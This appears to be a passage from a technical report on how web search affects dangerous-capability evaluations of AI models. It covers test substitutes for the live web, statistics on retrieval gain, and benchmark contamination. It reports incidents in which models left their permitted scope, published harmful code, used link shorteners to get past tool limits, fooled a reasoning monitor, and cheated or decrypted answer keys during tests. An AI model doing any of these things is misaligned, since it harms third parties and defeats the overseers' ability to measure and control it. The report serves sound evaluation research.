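A frozen corpus has no pages written after its date, which makes tests less realistic but is useful for studying capability drift. If a model with the same weights, scaffold and token budget scores 30% with a corpus frozen in March and 38% with one frozen in October, the 8-point difference comes from the documents, apart from chance. On the live web, a changed search engine or a closed website could also cause some of the difference.

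More seriously, the model can search only the documents that someone else has chosen. Chen, Ma and colleagues could build their corpus around known answers, and they left out about a third of the original questions. A tester of hacking or biology skills often has no single answer to work back from, and so has to guess which documents an attacker would find useful. A strong model might have thought of a source that the tester missed. Interactive sites are missing too, because a stored document cannot run a database query or accept a submitted form.

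### A cached copy of the web

A cache stores web pages as they were when a program fetched them, along with their addresses and links. The model can open a page, follow a link and go back, much as it would online. It makes more of its own choices than it would with a corpus built around the test questions. That seems to be why a developer would want a cache for training, where the tasks are too varied for anyone to collect documents for each.

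Testers can fill a cache with a broad crawl, or they can record the pages that models visit during earlier, supervised runs on the live web and play them back. A crawl collects pages without regard to the test, so it is large and still misses a great deal. Recording takes fewer resources, but the cache is biased towards the routes that older models took. If a newer model tries a better route, the page it needs is missing, and the test counts the result as a failure.

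A tester should log every request that the cache cannot serve. If 2% of requests fail on the live web and 25% fail in the cache, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Refreshing the cache adds newer pages, but scores from before and after the refresh are comparable only if the tester keeps the old copy. Pages behind a login are usually missing from the cache, and sites that need a live server, such as flight search, appear as dead pages.

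### A simulated web

Testers can build working imitations of interactive sites to see how a model behaves on them. WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), includes an online shop, discussion forum, code-hosting site and content management system that run on the tester's computers. A model can place orders, post messages and change settings, and the tester can return every site to its starting state after the run. If the model submits a sensitive form, nobody receives it. But a few imitation sites hold only a tiny part of what the real web contains, so they are far better for testing how well a model operates websites than for testing what it could learn from real ones.

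A language model can also make up web pages during the test. In one set of experiments, Anthropic had a second model write the result of every tool call, so the tested model could attack simulated systems without affecting real ones. This method is quick to set up and can cover almost any situation. The rules stay the same between runs, but the pages may change, because the simulator may answer the same request differently unless the tester stores its replies.

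The main weakness of using a simulator in dangerous-capability evaluations is that the retrieval gain depends on the simulator's knowledge. If the simulator has never learned a laboratory technique, the article it invents will be vague or wrong, and the tested model may fail as a result. A simulator with more knowledge than the tested model may supply help that no real page contains.

Simulated search may work better for training than for evaluation, because an evaluation also depends on the pages being true. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to search using results written by another model, and made those results worse as training went on. With a simulator of 7 billion weights, the trained models did about as well as models trained with a real search engine.

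### A packet of documents

The simplest substitute for live search is a folder of documents the tester chooses and gives to the model. Researchers do this in cyber tests when they supply the public notice of a known software flaw. The folder keeps nearly everything constant, since the tester knows exactly what the model could read. It needs no search engine, and an expert can check every page for accuracy.

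Giving the model a packet of documents chosen by an expert also removes the search from the test. With a good packet, the test measures what the model can do once someone has found the right documents, so the result may exceed what a novice would get from a model that had to look for them. The result may fall well short of that if the packet is poor, as it did with the generic context files in the previous section's coding tests. Neither result is an upper limit on what the model could do with search, because it might find better documents than the expert chose.

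Testing a model with a packet of documents is most informative when the model is also tested with a frozen corpus that contains the same documents. If it completes a task with the packet but not with the corpus, it can use the information but has trouble finding it. A better search tool could fix that soon after release, so a cautious developer should give the packet result more weight in a release decision.

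### Approved sites on the live web

A tester can also keep a live connection but let the model reach only sites on an approved list. A program between the model and the internet checks each request against the list and blocks requests to any other site. The model sees current pages and working sites, but the pages change from day to day even when the list stays the same. The model also cannot reach any site the tester did not think to include.

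A model can still do harm through an approved site. In the most serious of the incidents Anthropic analysed, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the site where programmers get most of their Python software. A tester could easily have approved PyPI, since a coding agent needs it for everyday work. A stricter arrangement would let the model read from approved sites but not upload, register or submit anything. The list of approved sites also has to cover redirects, because Claude has used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its fetch tool.

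Anthropic's August rules allow for live internet access in some outside evaluations of unreleased models. The company and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitors, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A separate monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. This suggests that a monitor for live runs should check where the traffic actually goes.

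### Checking a substitute against the live web

A tester can find out how much worse a model does with a substitute for the live web by running the same harmless tasks on both. The tasks should need the same kind of searching as the dangerous ones. For instance, tracing a fault in an old boiler through several manuals takes technical documents and some persistence. The tester keeps the weights, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts the same, and does both sets of runs in the same week so that the live web has little time to change.

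In an invented example, a model attempts 200 tasks each way. It solves 124 on the live web (62%) and 108 on the substitute (54%), a loss of 8 points. Of these tasks, it solves 96 both ways, 28 only on the live web and 12 only on the substitute. Because the tasks are the same, the tester can calculate the uncertainty from the 40 tasks where the results differ:

*standard error = √(28 + 12 − (28 − 12)²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.1 percentage points*

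The 95% range is about 2 to 14 points, so the substitute probably lowers the score, but by an uncertain amount. The 28 tasks solved only on the live web are worth examining. If most of them needed an interactive site, the tester could add interactive sites to the substitute.

In *DeepResearchGym*, Coelho, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a search tool over large stored crawls of the public web and gave it to agents that write research reports. The agents did about as well with it as with commercial search services, and the ranking of the systems stayed consistent. This is encouraging for broad crawls, but a hacking task may depend on one obscure page that the crawl missed, whereas many different pages can support a good report.

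No developer seems to have published such a comparison for a dangerous-capability evaluation, or for the cached web that OpenAI now uses in training. Even a good result on harmless tasks would leave some doubt, because a cache may cover household repairs well but specialist security forums badly. Adding the 8 points from the example to a hacking score would therefore not reliably give the live result.

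### Models that recognise a test

An artificial web may also help a model recognise that it is being tested. The ability to recognise this is called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The model and the humans both did better on agent tasks than on chats.

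A stored web adds its own clues that the model is being tested, such as news that stops on one date, links that lead nowhere and shops with no customers. These clues plausibly make models more likely to recognise a test, but no published experiment seems to have measured the effect by running the same tasks on both live and stored webs.

Models can also mistake the live internet for a simulation, as Anthropic's incidents show. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. One internal research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack once it realised the internet was real, though in most reruns from the same point it carried on. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of stating that there is no access,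 because the instruction still holds if the environment is misconfigured.

The effect of test awareness on a capability score is less obvious. A model that suspects a test might sandbag, which would make its score too low. But a model that thinks nothing is real might also attempt attacks it would otherwise decline, which helps a tester who wants to see its full ability. Awareness is a bigger problem for alignment tests, where the tester wants to know what the model would choose to do outside the test.

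To make such tests more realistic, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents. One exercise has a configuration mistake and no solution within the permitted scope, so the model has to decide whether to go outside that scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world, and it calls designing alignment tests that represent deployment an open research problem.

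Testers can measure whether a model's beliefs about its surroundings affect the result. Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts after editing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when the edited transcript suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Testers could apply the same method to a cached web by repairing dead links, updating dates and checking whether the score changes. It is safer to judge by the score than by the model's own account, since Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about possible harm and admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them.

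## Comparing scores with and without search

To measure what searching a live or stored web adds, testers run every task both with and without retrieval. They keep the model, prompt, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and grading the same. This is called a paired design because each task has a result in both conditions.

### What the paired design measures

As in the comparison of a stored web with the live one, only the tasks with different results affect the retrieval gain:

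*retrieval gain = (tasks solved only with search − tasks solved only without it) / all tasks*

Suppose a model attempts 200 questions about car maintenance, once with search and once without. It answers 90 correctly both times, 50 only with search and 20 only without. Its closed-book score is 55%, its open-book score is 70%, and the retrieval gain is 15 points. That gain is the net effect of search helping on 50 questions and hurting on 20, perhaps because the model dropped a correct answer after reading a bad web page. In a dangerous-capability evaluation those 20 still count, since a success proves the ability with or without search. The tester should therefore also report that the model answered 160 of the 200 questions (80%) correctly in at least one condition, and that it had two attempts at each.

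Published comparisons rarely match the two conditions this well. Developers tend to report scores "without tools" and "with tools", and the tools often include code execution as well as search. Separating the effects of search and code execution takes four conditions. In another invented example, a model scores 50% with no tools, 54% with code, 57% with search and 60% with both. Both tools together add 10 points, but search adds only 7 without code and 6 with it. If users will have code tools anyway, the relevant retrieval gain is 6 points.

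The token budget often changes too, because an agent that reads web pages needs far more tokens than a model that answers in one reply. The instructions can also differ. If the model is encouraged to guess in the closed-book run but asked for solid evidence in the open-book run, its closed-book score rises on any test that does not penalise wrong answers, and the gain from search looks smaller than it is.

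Refusals can also distort the comparison. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in a test of academic knowledge. Anthropic says that in some products, requests that trigger Fable 5's safety classifiers go to an older Claude model instead. Retrieved pages about viruses might trigger the classifiers more often than the question alone. The open-book run would then contain more refusals, or more answers from a weaker model.

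### Humanity's Last Exam

The academic test that Fable 5 partly refused is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests. They wanted questions with clear answers that nobody could quickly look up, so the exam mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, and a model can do well on it without search.

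When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored 25.4% on the exam without tools and 38.6% with them. The score without tools is close to the 24.5% that University of Sydney (2026) quoted from the exam's leaderboard the following January. Newer models have scored higher without tools than Grok 4 did with them. The table shows developers' figures as collected by R&D World (2026) for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, by CodingFleet for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* for DeepSeek.

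| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

With 2,500 questions, even the smallest of the differences is too large to be chance. Treating the two Mythos 5 runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.4 points. But it is unclear how much of any difference comes from search.

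Mythos Preview's with-tools condition included web search, page fetching, code execution and up to 3 million tokens, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens alone raised scores on this exam by 11.9 points on average, more than the 7.9-point difference between Mythos Preview's scores with and without tools, although their study also let models submit answers repeatedly. To guard against leaked answers, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked confirmed look-ups as wrong, which can only lower the with-tools score. DeepSeek's model card does not describe its tools, so its 17.3-point difference is hard to compare with the others.

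Any report of the gain from tools should also give the scores with and without them, as the two Mythos models illustrate. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the score without tools rose by 2.2 points and the score with tools barely changed. The gain shrank because the newer model could answer more without tools. A user with search has about the same capability with either model, and a safety decision should be based on that capability.

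Some published pairs of scores come from two different models. CodingFleet's table lists Mythos 5 at 64.5% with tools and 56.8% without, but the second figure belongs to Mythos Preview, so the gain appears to be 7.7 points instead of 5.5. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes a similar confusion between scores on the full exam and scores on its text-only questions.

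Closed-book scores are often missing for newer models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives with-tools scores of 57.2% for Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, but no scores without tools, so readers can't calculate the gain from retrieval. Each score is also the model's best at any effort setting, so a fair comparison would need the best closed-book score from the same settings.

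### BrowseComp

Search ought to matter much more on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions with hard-to-find answers. The leading models now get most of them right, with Astra at 91.5%, Opus 5 at 90.8% and Fable 5 at 87.4% in OpenAI's September table. *Section 6*, from the same digest of the April card, reports that the benchmark was already near saturation when Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer has a section on BrowseComp.

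Changing the scaffold can still change these scores. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, and Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. These gains are about as large as the total gain from tools for Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Anyone comparing a single model without search to a team of agents with search would therefore credit search with gains that came from using a team.

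Without tools, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly, 62.9 points below its score with search. Search must account for a large part of that difference, but not all of it can be credited to search, because Anthropic had also switched off the model's step-by-step thinking in the test without tools, which probably lowered the score. Even so, 24.0% is surprising, since the questions are supposed to require browsing. The digest attributes it to limited contamination, meaning that some test material had got into the training data, but a model with broad enough knowledge might also answer some of the questions without having seen them.

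### How much agents can answer from memory

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu studied whether search agents find answers on the web or mainly use it to check answers they already have. They first tested six models without any tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Each model had four attempts at a question and got credit if any of them was right.

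Without tools, models scored between 20.4% and 62.0% on BrowseComp, with an average of 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with search, a gain of 28.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. Search therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from 24.1 points to 3.2.

MiniMax gained less than DeepSeek partly because it had less room to improve, but it also gained a smaller share of what was left. It had 55.5% of the questions left to gain, and its net gain equals 51% of them. DeepSeek had 79.6% left, and its net gain equals 62% of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added far less: 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. Developers reported similar gains for most of the models in the table above.

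The comparison between MiniMax and DeepSeek is less reliable than it looks, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the closed-book runs with its thinking switched off and answered in a single reply, while an agent with tools could take up to 250 steps. The closed-book prompt also told models not to overthink and to make their best guess. DeepSeek's 20.4% is therefore probably too low and its 49.4-point gain too high, by an unknown amount. This does not weaken the finding that models can answer many of these questions from memory, because more thinking would probably have raised the closed-book scores further. That finding is partly due to the four attempts, however, which reward a model for making different guesses.

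### When the supporting documents are missing

Fan and colleagues then kept the search tool but removed the documents that supported the right answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, the frozen corpus described in the previous section, because its builders had labelled those documents for every question. The agents could search as usual, but they found only irrelevant pages and promising-looking pages that didn't settle the question.

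All six models in this test did worse than they had without search. Their average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, the best of the six without search, fell 36.5 points to 8.0%, while Kimi K2.6 ended at 2.3%. When their searches found nothing useful, the agents often failed to give the answers they would have given without search.

To find out why, Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page the agent had retrieved, and this share rose above 60% in later rounds. When an agent did retrieve a supporting document, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, with rates across four models ranging from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

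Fan and colleagues use the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for a pattern in which an agent produces a candidate answer from memory and then searches for support. The agent does badly when it has no candidate or finds no support.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Part of the fall to 6.2% may come from the prompts. The closed-book prompt required a best guess, while the search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation with sources cross-checked, so a model that found no evidence had some reason to give up its guess. The query measure may also overstate the dependence. If an agent infers from two pages that the missing person must be a certain architect, the name first appears in its reasoning, so a search for that name would seem to count as coming from the model. Thinking of candidates and checking them is also a good way to search. The low use of retrieved evidence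 is harder to explain in these ways.

The result suggests that open-book tests with a frozen corpus can be falsely reassuring. If the corpus lacks the documents that a dangerous task needs, the model may score lower with search than without. Testers should run the closed-book condition even when every real user will have search, and treat a negative retrieval gain as a possible sign of a fault in the corpus.

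### Questions about recent facts

The remaining experiment was designed to stop models from answering from memory, rather than to take away the documents. Fan and colleagues built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, with 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before its construction. They used six continuously updated sources covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They left out famous events, which a model might have learned about late in training, and facts that were still changing, such as box-office totals.

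Human writers turned these facts into puzzles with several steps and one short answer. Other people checked the evidence and looked for older pages that would reveal the answer. Three more people tried each question, and if any of them solved it within 30 minutes, Fan and colleagues discarded it. To check that the new questions were no harder than those in BrowseComp, they had a separate group attempt both sets with web search. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

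All eleven models in the main experiment scored below 2% without tools. With search, they averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The table shows scores for some of these models.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
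| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues summarise the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in their results it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8, with an average of 28.6. On BrowseComp, the agents finished many questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they were checking answers they already had. These quick finishes largely disappeared on the new questions.

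The ranking of the models also changed, though less than the paper suggests. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest score on BrowseComp but beat five other models on the new questions. However, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order), and three of the top four models were the same on both. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

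Search added 28.5 points even for MiniMax M2.5, the model with the best memory for BrowseComp. On the new questions, where memory was nearly useless, search added between 26 and 43 points for every model. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* therefore overstates the study's findings when it says that leading agents don't actually research on the established benchmarks. The agents could search for things they did not know, but they were much worse at it than their BrowseComp scores implied.

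### What old questions can tell a tester about drift

Capability drift comes partly from new documents, but a pre-release test can only use older material, much of which the model may have learned in training. The model's score with search then reflects both what it remembers and what it can find. For material published after release, only its ability to find and use documents helps.

The gain on old questions can therefore mislead in either direction. If a model already knows most of the material, search adds little. Mythos 5's 5.5-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is almost no guide to how it would do on a task that depends on a paper published next month. A developer who expected new documents to add about 5 points could be badly wrong, since search raised models' scores from under 2% to as much as 43% when the key fact was new. But a high open-book score can make a model look better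 at using new information than it is, as it did for GLM 5.1.

A tester can better estimate how much search will help a model after release by including tasks that depend on documents newer than its training data. The model's score without search should be near zero on those tasks. If it is, nearly all of the score with search comes from retrieval, and it measures how well the model can use information it wasn't trained on. The tester still has to guess how useful future documents will be.

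It is uncertain how far the LiveBrowseComp figures apply to today's strongest models. The tests without tools and the tests with blocked evidence used only models from Chinese companies. The main experiment added GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but all three have stronger successors. Newer models may be better at using what they retrieve, but a developer would need to repeat the experiment to find out.

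All the models also shared one scaffold and one search service, which makes the comparison fairer but may lower the scores. The scaffold limited each run to 256,000 tokens of working text and, unlike many commercial agents, did not summarise earlier work to make room. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 1.11 million tokens per BrowseComp question, more than four times that limit. This setup is weak elicitation by the standards of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a better scaffold might help most on the new questions, which took more searching.

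The questions are trivia, so scores on them could overstate or understate how much search helps with dangerous tasks. One puzzle starts from a recent software flaw and asks in which year a similar flaw appeared in an email marketing tool. An agent can answer it without being able to exploit either flaw, so a correct answer does not show that the model could use what it found. But the puzzle also deliberately hides the names of the products. A real attacker usually knows what software the target runs and can search for it directly, so finding the information may be much easier than in the benchmark. OpenAI reported results from a more practical test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Astra scored 100% on it and 39.0% on a version built from the previous three months' flaws, though the newer set may simply be harder.

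Questions that were too recent for one model's training data may be covered by a later model's. Fan and colleagues assembled the LiveBrowseComp questions in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Mythos 5.1, the date up to which its training data runs. That model may therefore have learned some of the answers in training. A tester using LiveBrowseComp with it should first check that its closed-book score is still close to zero, and write new questions if it is not.

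## Separating ability from looked-up answers

Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds a test's answers online during the test. It raises the open-book score but not the closed-book score, so the retrieval gain (the difference between the two) rises by the same amount. A tester who misses the contamination will credit the model with research or hacking skills when it only copied an answer.

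### Leaks in training and leaks during a test

If a test's answers get into the training data, the model can recall them with or without search, so its scores may be too high in both cases. Developers can filter the answers out of the data or use questions written after the data was collected, but neither step stops a model from searching for the answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that models can look up answers even to tests newer than the models themselves.

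Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that the builders of a test cannot certify it as free of looked-up answers, because whether a model finds them depends on the individual run. A model that had a clean run on Monday may find the answers on Tuesday because somebody posted them overnight.

Agents can find answers in the test environment as well as on the web. CAISI once left a solution in a configuration file that its agents could open. In early runs of *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of finding bugs in programs that run across several computers, agents searched the project's history for the later change that had fixed the bug. The folder names contained the bug's original number, which the agents could use as a search term. The builders removed the later history, renamed the folders and repeated every run in which the number still appeared.

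### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any of them was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. Other users had uploaded these copies without the originals' access controls. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the uploaded one and submitted the uploaded one.

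The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. The check was crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched Hugging Face addresses for the letters "hle", which also appear in "athlete", and it missed copies on all other sites.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. The contaminated questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the earlier accuracy, but their chart plots the difference between two accuracies, so points are more likely. The effect on the whole exam score is then:

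*3.4% of questions × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points*

If the 15% drop is relative to the earlier accuracy, rather than 15 percentage points, the effect is even smaller. CAISI's *Background*, a summary of earlier work, reports the drop but omits that it applies only to the contaminated questions. A reader who applied it to the whole exam would overestimate the effect by a factor of about thirty.

Half a point is also small compared with the gain from search, which roughly tripled the exam score of Perplexity's most thorough agent. But Hugging Face is only one site, so Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on the exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped, either by discussing the questions or by containing newer information. The size of this effect is uncertain because the date filter was unreliable for pages without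 dates.

A public test may get easier over time for any model that can search, because its answers can leak online. A tester who repeats the test a year after the model's release could mistake the effect of leaked answers for capability drift.

The amount of leakage also depends on the search tool. Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

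### Three levels of leakage

A link to a benchmark does not necessarily give away an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leakage and detect each one differently:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage** means that the search results include a link to a site that hosts datasets or exam questions, or an address containing a benchmark's name. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns.
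- **Question-context leakage** means that the agent retrieves the question's wording, or the passage it came from, without the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer leakage** means that the agent retrieves both the question and the answer. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether the page gives direct evidence for the answer. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

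Wang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of medical questions. The table shows the agent's scores and the share of questions for which it retrieved the answer. The shares are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Without search (%) | With search (%) | With search, no benchmark link (%) | Answer exposed (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
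| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.00 | 91.28 | 92.78 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 91.96 | 94.86 | 94.24 | 7.7 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.47 | 87.34 | 90.24 | 24.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.45 | 40.61 | 37.64 | 0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 15.44 | 24.83 | 20.78 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.15 | 76.17 | 74.38 | 3.0 |

Across the six benchmarks, finding a leaked answer multiplied the agent's chance of reaching the right answer on a given turn by 2.2 to 8.9. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 7.7% of the time when it found a leaked answer and 89.7% of the time one turn later. Finding only a link to the benchmark didn't help, and on five of the six benchmarks the agent was less likely to reach the right answer afterward. Finding the question without its answer had mixed effects, but on most benchmarks it made the agent more likely to find a leaked answer later.

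### How much the leaks inflated one score

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, and this figure comes from the 149 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The agent answered 23 of them correctly without search (15.44%) and 37 with it (24.83%), a gain of 9.4 points. On the 77 questions with no benchmark-related link in the results, it got 16 right (20.78%). On the other 72, it got 21 right (29.17%). The 4% matches the difference between the full score and the score on the link-free questions, so it is in points:

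*apparent inflation = 24.83 − 20.78 ≈ 4.1 points*

This calculation assumes that, without leaks, the agent would have done as well on all 149 questions as it did on the 77. But which group a question fell into depended on the agent's searches, so one group may have been harder. Comparing the two groups' closed-book scores would be a simple check.

On MedMCQA, the method gave a misleading result. The agent retrieved the answers to almost a quarter of the questions, yet it scored 2.9 points lower on the full set than on the questions where it found no benchmark links. It is more likely that harder questions led the agent to search more, and so to find more benchmark links, than that the leaked answers hurt its performance.

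The two groups in Humanity's Last Exam are small, so the 4.1-point estimate would be imprecise even if the groups were equally hard. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly −3 to 11 points.

Counting the exposed answers is safer. The agent retrieved the answers to only three of the 149 questions, and it got all three right. If it would otherwise have failed all three, the leaks added 2.0 points (3/149) and search still added 7.4. Most of the apparent inflation comes from 66 other questions, where the agent saw a benchmark-related link but neither the question's text nor its answer. It got 18 of those right (27.27%) without a leak, unless the detectors missed one. They may well have, since the answer detector overlooked one leak in six on the benchmark with human labels.

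A similar calculation suggests more inflation on MedMCQA. The agent got 95% of the 507 exposed questions right. Without search, it got 72% of the whole set right. If it would have got 72% of the exposed questions right without the leaks, the leaks added about 5.4 points to its overall score. This estimate is probably too high, because legitimate searching would have helped with some of those questions.

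Frequent leaks may also change a score very little. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. But it scored 97% without search, so leaks could add at most three points, and it scored 99% with search.

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) gave three small models the same questions under each of three conditions: with only the permitted documents, with an added source containing the right answer, and with the same source containing a wrong answer of the same type. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, so their success depended on the answer in the source, not just on having an extra source. Some of the difference may come from the wrong answer misleading them.

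The leak also hid a difference between two models. One led the other by 5.0 points when both had only the permitted documents, but trailed by 0.6 when both could find the right answer. Luo and Peng planted these answers, so the experiment cannot show how often leaks happen in ordinary tests.

### Lookups in cyber tests

Contamination matters more in cyber tests, because they have far fewer tasks. CAISI reviewed records of its past evaluations, including runs of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from real competitions. Competitors had published walkthroughs for many of these tasks. CAISI found four cases in which a model solved a task using a flag or walkthrough from the web, three by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's older o3, and none by the other models it checked. If a model attempted each of the 40 tasks once, three looked-up answers would account for 7.5 percentage points of its score.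 In CAISI's runs, the number of attempts varied by model, so the effect on its scores is unclear.

The models fetched the walkthroughs with the command line and Python, not with a search tool. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, CAISI had allowed internet access so that models could install the software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Because a model that can run code may be able to reach the web without a search tool, a closed-book run needs to block internet access as well.

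AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers a wider range of behaviour. It counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut. All five models in AISI's cyber tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

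These rates are much higher than CAISI's handful of cases, but they measure something different. They include online searches, attacks on systems other than the target, and attempts to get the solution out of the scoring software, whether or not they worked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Its automated monitor may have missed some attempts, though.

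AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods matter more, so testers can't assume that a weaker model needs less checking.

### When the model recognises the test

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Encryption keeps answers out of ordinary search results, but it offers little protection against a model that can identify the test and run code.

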